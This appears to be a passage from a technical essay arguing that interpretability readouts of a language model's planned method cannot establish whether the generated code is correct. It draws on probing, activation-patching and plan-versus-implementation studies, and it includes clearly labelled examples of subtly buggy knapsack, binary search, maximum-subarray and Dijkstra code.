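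The base model failed the digits task for a different reason. Its features encoded "max", and the researchers found none for `digits`, the word that opens the sorting program, so there was no correct plan to restore. A readout would have been accurate, and anyone who understood the task could have seen from "max" that the method was wrong. The tetrahedral case is more likely to mislead an observer because part of what the readout shows is correct.

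### Plans that the model encodes but does not use

In the tetrahedral case, another plan overrode the right one. A plan can also have no effect because the model gets the same information elsewhere. Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in *Where's the Plan?* with rhyming couplets on three open model families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the hidden state at the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better there than at the positions that followed, so information about the rhyme was clearly present before the second line began.

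They then used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state from one run with the corresponding one from another. While a model was completing one couplet, they replaced its hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the ending to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, which is wide because the figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at any layer, but patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. When generating the rhyme, these two models apparently used that word directly and made little use of the rhyme information copied to the line break.

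The same could happen when a model writes code. If the model draws on the task description again at each step, changing the method encoded in its activations at the end of the prompt would not change the code. Ma and Rui studied only rhymes, so this would still need to be tested on code.

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) applies linear probes to coding agents, which edit a program and run tests over many steps. The probes decode four properties of the current program and can predict the outcome of an edit up to 25 steps ahead. But successful prediction meets only the first of the two criteria for a plan. An agent working on a hard problem may be likely to fail for the next 25 steps, and a probe could detect the difficulty even if the agent has no plan for its edits.

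Sometimes the model uses a plan, but too weakly to make the surrounding text fit it. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but wrote "there are 1 dog". In the "accountant" task, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had features for the right word but often wrote "a" before it. Multiplying the strength of those features by five made "an" much more likely. These mid-sized models also had far fewer planning features active when they failed on such sentences than when they succeeded.

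In these errors, the planned word was correct, but a small word whose form depended on it was wrong. A program can fail similarly when its method is right but a detail doesn't match it, such as an index that doesn't match the sort order.

The larger Qwen-3 models did better on the short sentences, and the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. On couplets, however, even the larger models rarely shaped the line to lead up to the rhyme. Results from Gemma-2-2B, or from a task that needs a plan only one word ahead, are therefore not a good measure of what larger models can plan.

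### Available answers and ready answers

In the experiments above, researchers changed a plan and looked at the text that followed. *From Brewing to Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead follows a correct answer from layer to layer as a model computes a single token. The models read short Python programs, rather than writing code, and had to predict the result, which was always a single digit from 0 to 9. Because the answer was so short, the researchers could check the hidden state at every layer against the correct result.

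The experiments covered 16 models, each tested on 24,300 programs. Most of the detailed results are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a 28-layer code model. One program starts with a = 3 and b = 4, and a loop replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a + 1) four times. The pair becomes (4,4), (4,5), (5,5) and then (5,6), so the program returns 5, the final value of a. The prompt ends with a request for this value, written as a comment, and the model's next token is its answer.

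Chen and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a model can have the answer. The answer is *available* at a layer if a linear probe can recover the correct digit from the last token's hidden state. It is *ready* if the model's remaining layers can turn that hidden state into the correct digit without further access to the program.

To test readiness, the researchers used context-stripped decoding. They ran the model on the full prompt and saved the last token's hidden state at layer ℓ. Then they ran the model on the closing comment alone and replaced the last token's hidden state at layer ℓ with the saved one. The remaining layers could attend only to the comment, so information about the answer had to come from the saved hidden state.

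The comment by itself already makes some digits more likely than others, and "1" in particular. The researchers therefore subtracted the scores it produces without any replacement:

z_ℓ = z_patched,ℓ − z_baseline.

Here z_patched,ℓ holds the token scores after the replacement at layer ℓ, and z_baseline holds the scores for the comment alone. If the correct digit has the highest score in z_ℓ, the model can decode the answer from that hidden state. The study places readiness at the first layer where this test and the probe are both correct.

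In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe first found the correct digit at 14% of the model's depth on average, or around the fourth layer. Readiness came at about 50% of the depth. In programs that reached both points, the average gap was 10.7 layers, or 38% of the network. A probe's first correct reading can be a lucky guess, which would exaggerate the gap, so the researchers also required the probe to be correct at two or three layers in a row. The average gap was still around 10 layers.

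A readout in that gap would show the right answer before the model could decode it, and for some programs the model never could. On programs with nested function calls, the best probe recovered the correct digit 72.2% of the time, but the study's counts imply that the model answered only about 30% correctly. Part of this difference may come from what the probe learned from its labels. Even so, a researcher who relied on the probe would have greatly overestimated the model's ability on these programs.

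### Correct answers that later layers lose

The study sorts the programs into four groups by outcome. The shares below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and leave out the 2.7% of programs for which the probe never found the correct digit.

| Outcome | Answer ready at some layer? | What happened afterwards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | Yes | The final answer was correct | 41.5% |
| Overprocessed | Yes | The final answer was wrong | 26.4% |
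| Misresolved | No | The late layers settled on one wrong digit | 8.5% |
| Unresolved | No | The late layers settled on no digit | 23.7% |

The last two rows describe the internal process, and the model still gave the correct final answer for some of these programs. Among all programs that never reached readiness, it was right 17.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. It did best on the easier ones, where it may have found the answer in a way that the test does not detect.

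The overprocessed cases matter most for anyone who wants to rely on a readout, because in them the model had the correct answer in a usable form and then gave a different one. They make up 26.4 of the 67.9 percentage points in the first two rows, so the model gave a wrong answer in almost two in five of the cases where it had the correct one ready.

Longer calculations made this worse. When arithmetic programs went from two steps to four, the overprocessed share rose from 25.4% to 47.5% and the resolved share fell from 42.6% to 12.6%. Among programs whose answer was ready at some layer, the proportion that the model then got wrong rose from 37% to 79%. The probe first found the answer at about the same depth in both cases, so an early readout would have shown little of this difference.

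Some of these losses may not be real, because with 28 layers, both tests could return the correct digit at the same layer by chance. When the researchers required this at three consecutive layers, about a quarter of the programs that had counted as ready no longer did. They report that overprocessed cases remained substantial under this stricter rule.

An intervention supports the view that a usable answer had existed. For overprocessed programs, the researchers took the hidden state h_ready from the layer where the answer first became ready and mixed it back in two layers later:

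h_new = 0.7 h_later + 0.3 h_ready.

This repaired 47.8% of the cases on average across the six kinds of program. The rate was highest for programs that only pass a value along (67.3%), and was 39.6% for arithmetic. Completely replacing the later hidden state repaired 10.4%, largely because hidden states from earlier layers are much smaller in magnitude and the later layers could not process them properly.

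The mixing experiment is evidence about the cause of the error, since information from the earlier layer often reversed it. But mixing is not a practical way to fix a model's answers. When the researchers applied it to arithmetic programs the model had got right, only 60% stayed right. It also requires knowing the correct answer, to find the layer where that answer first became ready.

In a smaller analysis of 84 overprocessed programs, the wrong digit typically overtook the correct one permanently at layer 22 of 28. The attention layers seemed mainly responsible in this model. In the Llama and DeepSeek models, the multi-layer perceptrons contributed more, so a monitor built around one component might not work on another model family.

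Adding nested function calls mostly kept the answer from becoming ready, whereas adding arithmetic mostly caused the model to lose an answer that was already ready. With one level of calls, 61.1% of programs were resolved and 19.1% were unresolved. With three levels, 2.5% were resolved and 57.4% were unresolved. The share of programs whose answer became ready fell from 78% to 40%. The figures imply that the model also lost answers at three levels, since almost none of the programs in that 40% ended with a correct answer.

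### What carries over to writing code

None of these percentages can be applied to generated programs, because generating a digit takes one pass through the network and generating a program takes one pass per token. The test programs were also short and artificial, and the largest of the 16 models had 14 billion parameters.

The distinction between available and ready information does apply to code, because it concerns how hidden states relate to outputs in general. A probe that finds "sort" before the code begins shows that the method is available, but not that the model can act on it, or that it still does so when it reaches the line where the method is needed.

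Writing code also requires understanding the code already written. Once Gemma has written `digits.sort()`, that step is fixed in the text. But to choose the index `n-i-1`, the model has to work out that the list is now in ascending order. This is a question about what existing code does, and Chen and colleagues found that models can have the correct answer to such a question in the middle layers and still give a wrong one at the end. If that happened here, Gemma could write the wrong index even after planning to sort and doing so.

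In a pilot with 200 two-digit answers, an error in the first digit also disrupted the model's computation of the second. Supplying the correct first digit made the second more accurate. These preliminary results suggest that a wrong token early in a program could similarly cause errors in the rest of the code, even if the hidden states at the start had encoded the right method.

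## How one correct method yields both right and wrong programs

If a program for the digits task sorts the list as planned but reads it from the wrong end, the only error is in the last step, from the method to the code. A better readout would not help, because the readout was already correct.

### A short proof

Suppose programs A and B both carry out the method that the readout labels M, but only A meets the specification. A researcher wants to judge each program from its label alone.

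Program A is correct and program B is not, but both have the label M. A verdict that depends only on the label therefore gives both programs the same answer. It is wrong about B if that answer is "correct" and wrong about A if it is "incorrect".

The word "sort" describes eight programs for the digits task, but only two of them are correct. Giving all eight the same verdict would misjudge six if the verdict were "correct" and two if it were "incorrect".

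A label can still help estimate how likely a program is to be correct. If 90% of the programs that a model writes under the label "sort" are correct, the next one probably is too. But someone has to run programs to measure that rate, and it may not hold for another model or task.

The words "as the readout labels it" matter because some definitions of an algorithm would exclude program B. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that implement it, all of which are "essentially" the same. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) notes that all programs in such a set compute the same function. A program that returns 1456 for [4,5,6,1] and one that returns 6541 compute different functions, so they cannot implement the same algorithm under this definition.

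The inference would still fail under the stricter definition. Someone would have to establish that a program computes the right function before placing it in the right set, and that is what the readout was supposed to show. The readout also produced its label before the program existed.

It is also not always clear whether two programs use the same method. Comparing outputs alone would group different methods together. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) gives the example of a fast algorithm for finding the network of least total weight that connects a set of points, and a search through every possible network. Both give the same outputs, but nobody would call them the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) that no precise rule can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm".

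One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version divides and keeps the remainder, while the other repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. It is debatable whether these are one algorithm or two, but a readout of "Euclid" would fit both. For the numbers 1,000,000,000 and 1, the remainder version finishes after one division. The subtraction version needs 999,999,999 subtractions, too many for a Python program with a time limit of a few seconds.

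### Four miscoded solutions

The faulty programs below are constructed illustrations, not the output of a model. Each one follows a well-known method and gets one detail wrong.

In the 0/1 knapsack problem, every item has a weight and a value. The task is to find the greatest total value that fits within a given capacity, using each item at most once. A common method keeps a single row of numbers, in which `best[c]` is the greatest value found so far for capacity c:

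```python
def knapsack(capacity, items):
    best = [0] * (capacity + 1)
    for w, v in items:
        for c in range(capacity, w - 1, -1):
            best[c] = max(best[c], best[c - w] + v)
    return best[capacity]
```

The inner loop goes through the capacities in descending order. With a capacity of 4 and one item of weight 2 and value 3, it first sets `best[4]` to `best[2] + 3`. Because `best[2]` is still 0, the result is 3, which is correct.

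The faulty version has `range(w, capacity + 1)`, so the loop ascends. It sets `best[2]` to 3 before it reaches `best[4]`, then adds the item again and returns 3 + 3 = 6. The row now mixes totals that include the current item with totals that don't. This program correctly solves a different problem, in which each item can be used any number of times. It also gives the right answers to the 0/1 problem when every item weighs more than half the capacity, because a second copy would never fit.

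Binary search repeatedly looks at the middle element of what is left of a sorted array. Many Java programs compute the middle position this way:

```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

An `int` in Java has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose a program searches an array from position 1,500,000,000 to position 2,000,000,000 and finds the midpoint by adding the two positions and halving the sum. The sum should be 3,500,000,000, but it wraps around to 3,500,000,000 − 2^32 = −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, which is not a position in any array, so Java stops with an error. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids the large sum and gives the correct midpoint, 1,750,000,000.

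Unlike the other three faults, this one has a documented history in published code. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported it in the binary search that Bloch had written for Java's standard library, where it had gone unnoticed for about nine years. It can appear once an array has 2^30 elements (about a billion). The textbook *Programming Pearls* had the same fault for two decades, although its author, Jon Bentley, had proved the program correct and tested it. Bentley described the faulty line as taking the average of the two positions and rounding down, which is a correct step of the method. One of the repairs Bloch proposed for C and C++ needed a correction in 2008 because the C standard did not guarantee that it would work.

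Factor Language Blog's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) attributes the problem to machine arithmetic in languages such as C and Java. Python's integers can grow to any size, so the equivalent Python line, `(low + high) // 2`, is correct. The same method, coded the same way, is therefore correct in Python but faulty in C and Java.

A quiz on the Communications of the ACM blog shows how hard it is to tell such programs apart. It presents a series of binary searches, and all the versions before the sixth are incorrect. A single failing input is enough to prove each of them wrong. For version 6, readers have to find an argument that it is correct.

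The maximum subarray problem asks for the largest sum of any unbroken, non-empty stretch of a list. One method goes through the list once and keeps the best sum that ends at the current element:

```python
def max_subarray(a):
    best = current = a[0]
    for x in a[1:]:
        current = max(x, current + x)
        best = max(best, current)
    return best
```

For [-3,-1,-2] the correct answer is −1, the middle element alone. The faulty version starts both variables at 0 and loops over the whole list. The variable `current` becomes −3, then −1, then −2. None of these is larger than 0, so `best` stays at 0 and the program returns 0, which is not the sum of any non-empty stretch of the list.

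The fault only shows when every number in the list is negative. If a test uses ten random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, all ten are negative in one case out of 1,024. A hundred such tests have only about a 9% chance of exposing the fault. If the specification allows an empty stretch, whose sum is 0, the program is correct.

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route through a network. It keeps a queue of nodes (the points of the network) with the length of a route to each, and always takes out the node with the shortest one. Only then does it close the node, meaning that it accepts the route as final:

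```python
from heapq import heappush, heappop

def shortest(graph, start, goal):
    queue, closed = [(0, start)], set()
    while queue:
        d, node = heappop(queue)
        if node == goal:
            return d
        if node in closed:
            continue
        closed.add(node)
        for nxt, length in graph[node]:
            if nxt not in closed:
                heappush(queue, (d + length, nxt))
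```

Suppose the network has an edge from S to A of length 5, one from S to B of length 1 and one from B to A of length 1. Starting at S, the program queues A with 5 and B with 1. It takes out B first and queues A again, now with 1 + 1 = 2. It then takes out A with 2 and returns the correct answer.

The faulty version closes each node as soon as it enters the queue:

```python
            if nxt not in closed:
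                closed.add(nxt)
                heappush(queue, (d + length, nxt))
```

It also starts with S closed and omits both the check and the `closed.add(node)` after the goal test. When it takes B out of the queue, node A is already closed, so it returns 5 without ever queuing the shorter route. Closing nodes this early is correct in breadth-first search, a simpler method for networks whose edges all have the same length. A program that mixes the two methods will pass every test on such a network.

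In each of the four cases, the correct code depends on a detail that the method's name doesn't specify: whether an item can be used twice, how large an integer can become, whether an empty stretch counts, or whether the edges differ in length. A readout of "knapsack" or "Dijkstra" would be accurate for both the correct and the incorrect program.

Programs for many other algorithms can have faults this small. *QuixBugs*, a benchmark for program-repair tools, contains 40 programs, most of them classic algorithms, each with a defect in a single line. Its faulty knapsack program keeps a full table instead of a single row, so the direction of the loop doesn't matter. But it uses `<` where it needs `<=`, so it leaves out any item that exactly fills the remaining space, and it fails 6 of its 10 tests. The programs come from a bug-fixing contest that the start-up Quixey ran from 2011 to 2013, so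 they don't show how often such errors occur in practice.

### How small risks add up

Even the six-line knapsack function above has about nine such details to get right: the length of the row, its initial value, the three arguments of the inner `range`, the index `c - w`, the comparison with the old value, the value added and the position returned.

If a program depends on N choices and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are right is p^N. For 40 choices that are each right 99% of the time,

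0.99^40 ≈ 0.669.

About a third of such programs would contain at least one error, even if the method were correct in every case. To get all 40 choices right in 99% of programs, the writer could make only about one error in 4,000 choices.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how many steps a model can complete before its chance of a flawless run falls to s:

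H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is about 69 steps. With p = 0.999 it is about 693, so a tenth of the error rate allows a run about ten times as long.

The researchers also tested whether models fail at long tasks when the instructions supply the whole plan and all the knowledge it requires. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

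All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy therefore averaged at most about 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy at the start. *LEAD* (2026) likewise attributes many failures on long puzzles to errors in carrying out simple steps when the plan is trivial or provided.

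Adding numbers differs from writing code, and these models answered without reasoning first. Models that write out their reasoning did far better. When Sinha and colleagues gave them many words at once, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and be right at least 80% of the time. If its errors were independent, it made only about one error per 10,000 steps. The 99% in the example above is therefore not an estimate for any particular model.

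### Why independence is only an approximation

A formula that needs no assumption of independence is

P(all right) = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_N,

where c_i is the probability that choice i is right when all the choices before it were right. The simpler p^N follows only if every c_i equals p.

In real programs, errors in different choices often share a cause. A writer who wrongly believes that Python's `range` includes its end point may get every loop bound wrong. If all 40 choices were always right or wrong together, 99% of programs would be flawless. At the other extreme, if no program ever contained more than one error, 40 × 1% = 40% of programs would contain an error and 60% would be flawless. As long as each choice is right 99% of the time, the share of flawless programs lies between 60% and 99%, however the errors are related.

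An error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

Agents show a similar pattern. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in which AI agents repaired software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. A step was about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. In software engineering, the error rate was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Many of these errors were in reasoning or planning, so the figures do not measure miscoding.

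How this affects the share of flawless programs, compared with p^N, depends on how one measures p. Suppose 40 choices followed the two software-engineering rates. In the long run, about 4.8% of choices would be wrong, and using that average gives 0.952^40, or about 14%. But a flawless program never contains a choice that follows an error, so every choice after the first has the 3.0% error rate. If the first choice does too, the correct figure is 0.97^40, or about 30%.

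What does increase is the number of faults in the programs that have any. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a rough model in which each earlier error adds to the risk of the next. If the risk without earlier errors is q at every step, the risk at step t is

q_t ≈ q(1 + c)^(t−1),

where c measures how strongly earlier errors affect later ones. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not fit c to data. With q = 1% and c = 0.05, the risk at step 40 is about 6.7%, and the expected number of errors in 40 steps rises from 0.4 to 1.2. The chance of no error at all is still 67%.

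The formula underestimates success when agents recover from their mistakes. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the cases in which they had made a mistake. An agent that can run its code may see an error message and fix the line, but a model that writes a program in one go gets no such feedback. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats p^N as a baseline because recovery and dependence between steps can push the true success rate well above or below it.

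Choices also differ in difficulty. Critics of language models have applied the formula to every token, which would give a 400-token program with a 1% error rate only a 1.8% chance of being right. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens are almost certain once the text before them is fixed, and that only 5% to 10% depend on distant context. They propose

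P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where k of the n tokens are key tokens with error rate e_key, and the rest have a much lower rate e_non. If 40 of the 400 tokens are key tokens with a 1% error rate and the others are never wrong, the result is again 67%.

This is a good reason to count choices instead of tokens. But the proposal is a synthesis of earlier work, and nobody has measured its quantities together on one benchmark. It also relies partly on evidence from ordinary text, where most errors are harmless, like a different synonym. Errors in code are more likely to matter, as the `<` in the faulty knapsack program shows.

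### Would a more detailed plan be enough?

One could object that the labels in these examples were too coarse. A readout of "go through the capacities in descending order" would not have matched the faulty knapsack program.

More detail rules out some programs, but these can include correct ones. Suppose a readout for the digits task shows that the program sorts and that the order is descending. Four of the eight programs remain and one is right, so the proportion is still one in four. If the readout also shows which end the program reads from, two programs remain, one of which stops a digit early. The readout must also show where the loop ends to leave a single program.

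At that point the plan has fixed every choice that affects the program's behaviour, so it is already a program, whatever its notation. Yanofsky quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who admitted that he knew no way to define a particular algorithm except in a programming language. Yanofsky also describes the extreme view that no two programs are the same, so each is its own algorithm. A readout as detailed as this plan would identify the program the model was about to write, but it would no longer describe a method in the ordinary sense.

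Someone would still have to check the plan, because a wrong instruction such as "Go through the capacities in ascending order" is as detailed as the correct one. Checking 40 such details against the specification is the same work as checking the code. The readout could also introduce errors. If it were right about each of the 40 details 99% of the time, independently, the whole plan would be accurate only 67% of the time. Even then, the model could write code that differs from the plan, so a researcher would have to compare the two.

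Even finished code may not fully determine a program's result. Blass and colleagues point out that C may let the compiler choose the order in which to evaluate the parts of an expression. If two parts change the same variable, the order can affect the result, and no general procedure can decide for every program whether it does. Pseudo-code, the informal notation people usually use to write down algorithms, is even less precise.

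A more detailed plan is still useful, even short of that extreme. If a readout could reliably show the direction of a loop, a reader could catch one of the four faults above before the model wrote any code. The word lists that current lenses produce rarely contain such details.

### Does the prompt already determine the program?

Another objection is that in greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, the prompt and the weights determine the entire program, including any errors, before the first token appears. So the information about whether the program will be correct seems to be there already.

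The digits of a large number determine its prime factors, but a person who knows only the digits still has to work out the factors. Similarly, the general way to find out which program the activations lead to is to let the model finish writing it. Someone then has to compare the program with the specification.

This is consistent with the proof. Let h stand for the activations over the whole prompt, D(h) for the program that greedy decoding produces from them, and r(h) for the label that a readout gives. Two sets of activations can lead to different programs, D(h₁) ≠ D(h₂), and still get the same label, r(h₁) = r(h₂) = M, because the label leaves out the difference between them. A readout designed to predict correctness might detect part of that difference, but only experiments can show how much.

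Correctness also depends on things the activations don't contain. The faulty Java midpoint calculation works as long as every array has fewer than 2^30 elements. If the prompt doesn't mention the size of the arrays, greedy decoding determines which line of code the model writes, but whether that line fails depends on the arrays the program is later given.

Many applications sample tokens at random according to their probabilities instead of using greedy decoding. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes how a sampled token can differ from the greedy one, and how a small early change can then affect the probabilities of all later tokens.

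Suppose a model has written the knapsack function up to the inner `range(`. It gives a 90% probability to a descending loop and 10% to an ascending one, which would be wrong. If it writes the rest ten times, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten programs has the ascending loop. The prompt, the weights and all the activations up to that bracket are identical in every run.

There is indirect evidence that samples often differ in this way. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which researchers sampled several solutions to each of a set of mathematical word problems and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points. Voting can help only if the samples disagree, so the same model must have given both right and wrong answers to many of the problems.

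With sampling, even a perfect readout of everything the model has computed before the bracket would show at most the 10% risk, not which of the ten programs will be faulty.

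## How often a correct plan is miscoded

The faulty knapsack and Dijkstra programs are constructed examples, so they do not show how often a language model turns a correct method into wrong code. Measuring that requires judging the plan and the program separately. Researchers cannot yet read a whole plan for a program from a model's activations, so they have used written plans to measure it.

### Coding from an expert's plan

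Hadhoud and colleagues collected 83 problems from seven contests held between 2017 and 2025. Four were regional rounds of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), and three were midterm exams of a programming course at the National University of Singapore. They avoided problems from the large public contest sites because models are more likely to have been trained on their solutions. Each problem came with its full official test suite and an editorial, which is an explanation of the solution by the person who set or tested the problem.

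Nineteen models each wrote three C++ programs for every problem: one from the problem statement alone, one from the statement and an editorial the model had written itself, and one from the statement and the expert's editorial. Prompts with an editorial included an instruction to follow it exactly. The models had one attempt at each program, which had to pass every test within the time and memory limits.

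| Pass rate | No plan | Own plan | Expert's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 45.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.8% | 6.0% | 8.4% |

The expert's plan helped every model, and Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most, 31 percentage points. But the models still failed more than 60% of the time on average. On the hardest third of the problems, the average pass rate rose only from 8.0% to 16.5%.

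GPT-5, the strongest of the 19 models, solved 69 of the 83 problems when given the expert's plan. It failed on one of the 26 easiest problems, two of the 28 in the middle and 11 of the 29 hardest. Hadhoud and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the failures that remain when a model has a correct plan.

Having the models write their own plans before coding made almost no difference to their average performance. Eight models did better, ten did worse and one stayed the same. The researchers suggest that a flawed plan can commit a model to an approach it might otherwise have avoided. *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?* (2024) had found that asking models for an explanation and pseudocode before the program did not significantly improve performance.

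In 91 of the 4,731 runs, the model produced no C++ that a compiler could process because it declined to solve the problem, stopped before reaching the code or wrote the program in Python. Most of these runs came from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study counts them as compile errors even though they aren't coding errors, so it slightly overstates how often models miscode a plan.

### An expert's verdict on the models' plans

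When a model codes from its own plan, the pass rate includes both correct and incorrect plans. To separate them, an expert graded the 22 plans that DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 had written for the 11 problems of the 2025 exam. The expert, an International Olympiad in Informatics medallist and former ICPC World Finals competitor, did not know which model had written each plan. A plan counted as correct only if its method would solve the problem within the contest's limits.

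| Plan | Accepted | Too slow | Crashed | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (15) | 12 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Incorrect (7) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Of the correct plans, 80% led to accepted programs. GPT-5 got accepted programs from eight of its nine correct plans, and DeepSeek R1 from four of its six.

The clearest example of a miscoded solution is DeepSeek R1's program for a problem called Keep the Ordering. R1 had the same plan as the expert, which was to build a list of valid numbers in advance and then find each answer by binary search. But its program converted a number to text every time it checked one, which made it too slow. GPT-5 had the same plan, and its program passed.

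DeepSeek R1's program for Easygoing Workplace was also too slow, but its plan may have been part of the cause. In the problem, every employee of a company has a higher number than their superior, and the plan didn't take this into account. Neither did GPT-5's plan, yet its program passed with a different method. If the expert had graded DeepSeek R1's plan as too slow, the count would be 12 out of 14, or 86%.

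The third failure was a crash in GPT-5's program for a geometry problem. The paper doesn't print the code or give the cause, which could be anything from a bad array index to running out of memory.

None of these three programs failed the way the constructed knapsack program does, by returning a wrong answer. With so few cases this may be chance, and the larger sample described below did include programs that returned wrong answers although a model had judged their plans correct.

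### A matching label on a wrong plan

One of the incorrect plans shows how little a method's name can reveal. In Dependency Flood, university students must take courses in a certain order, and everyone must be able to finish within K semesters. The program must accept or reject each proposal to make course u a prerequisite of course v.

The expert's method keeps two numbers for each course. The first, f, is the length of the longest chain of prerequisites leading to the course, and the second, b, is the length of the longest chain leading on from it. The program should accept a proposal only if

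f_u + b_v + 1 < K.

In one of the problem's examples, K is 2 and course 1 is already a prerequisite of course 2. The program has to reject a proposal to put course 2 before course 3, then accept one to put course 3 before course 4. The last proposal is to put course 1 before course 3. No chain leads to course 1, so f₁ = 0, but course 3 now leads to course 4, so b₃ = 1. The sum is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, which is not less than K, so the program should reject the proposal.

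GPT-5's plan tracked only the chains leading to each course. Without b, the sum in the last step is 1, and the program would accept. Students would then have to take courses 1, 3 and 4 in turn, which would take three semesters instead of two.

The expert also tagged each plan with the type of algorithm it used, such as dynamic programming or graph traversal. GPT-5's faulty plan had the same tags as the correct one, because both traverse a graph. On Easygoing Workplace, though, both models had correct plans whose tags differed from the editorial's. DeepSeek R1's tags matched the editorial's on 6 of the 11 problems, and GPT-5's on 7.

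These tags resemble the single words that a lens can read from a model's activations. If a lens had shown "graph" before GPT-5 wrote its program, it would have accurately described a wrong plan.

To compare tags and plans on a larger scale, Hadhoud and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, grade all the plans that the 19 models had written. It agreed with the expert on whether a plan was correct in 18 of 22 cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.61, which implies that two graders who marked plans correct at the same rates as these two would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing large groups of plans, but not for relying on a single grade.

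For each model, the researchers calculated how strongly these grades correlated with whether the program passed, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.79 for the correctness of the plan, and between −0.10 and 0.42 for an exact match of the tags. The right type of algorithm was therefore much weaker evidence that the program would pass than a whole plan that was correct.

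### An estimate for a readout

Suppose a future readout reports that a model has a correct plan, and that such reports are right 95% of the time. The chance that the program passes is

P(pass) = r × c + (1 − r) × w.

Here r is the share of reports that are right, c is the chance that a program passes when the plan is correct, and w is the chance that it passes when the plan is wrong. With r = 0.95, c = 12/15 = 0.8 and w = 0, the result is 0.76.

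Although the readout was nearly always right, 24% of the programs would fail. In 19% of all programs, the model coded a correct plan badly, and in the other 5% the readout was mistaken. A perfect readout would therefore raise the pass rate by only 4 points, to 80%.

The assumption that wrong plans never succeed has little effect on this figure. With seven failures in seven cases, the 95% interval for w extends up to about 41%, but even that value would give a pass rate of only 78%. Some wrong plans probably do succeed, since a few that Gemini 3 Pro judged wrong led to accepted programs.

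The value of c matters much more, and 15 plans are too few to measure it precisely. The 95% interval for 12 out of 15 is roughly 55% to 93%, so the estimate could be anywhere from 52% to 88%. The real uncertainty is larger because all the plans come from one exam and had one grader, and five of the problems appear twice.

The estimate also depends on the model and the problem. It would be 84% with GPT-5's eight out of nine and 63% with DeepSeek R1's four out of six. If c is GPT-5's pass rate with an expert plan on the hardest third of the problems, the estimate is 59%. It would probably be much higher than any of these on short exercises like the digits task.

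The plans that a readout detects may not be typical of correct plans in general. If simple plans are easier both to detect and to code, c would be higher for detected plans than for undetected ones.

The readout would still be useful. Twelve of the 22 graded plans led to accepted programs, a pass rate of about 55%. Knowing for certain that a plan was correct would raise the expected pass rate to 80%.

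### Failures that may not be coding errors

Some failures with an expert's plan may have happened because the model did not understand it. Experts write editorials for experienced contestants and leave a lot out. The editorial for Dependency Flood gives the condition for accepting a proposal and leaves the proof as an exercise. DeepSeek R1's own plan for that problem used the same algorithm, and the annotator found it easier to follow. All 19 models generally wrote longer plans than the experts did.

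DeepSeek R1 solved 38 problems with its own plans and 36 with the experts' plans. It did better with its own plans only on the easiest third, where it solved 23 of 26 problems with them and 17 with the experts'. So at least six of the nine easy problems it failed with an expert's plan were ones for which it could write a correct program. On the middle third, it solved 15 problems with the experts' plans and 11 with its own, perhaps because it more often failed to find a correct method by itself.

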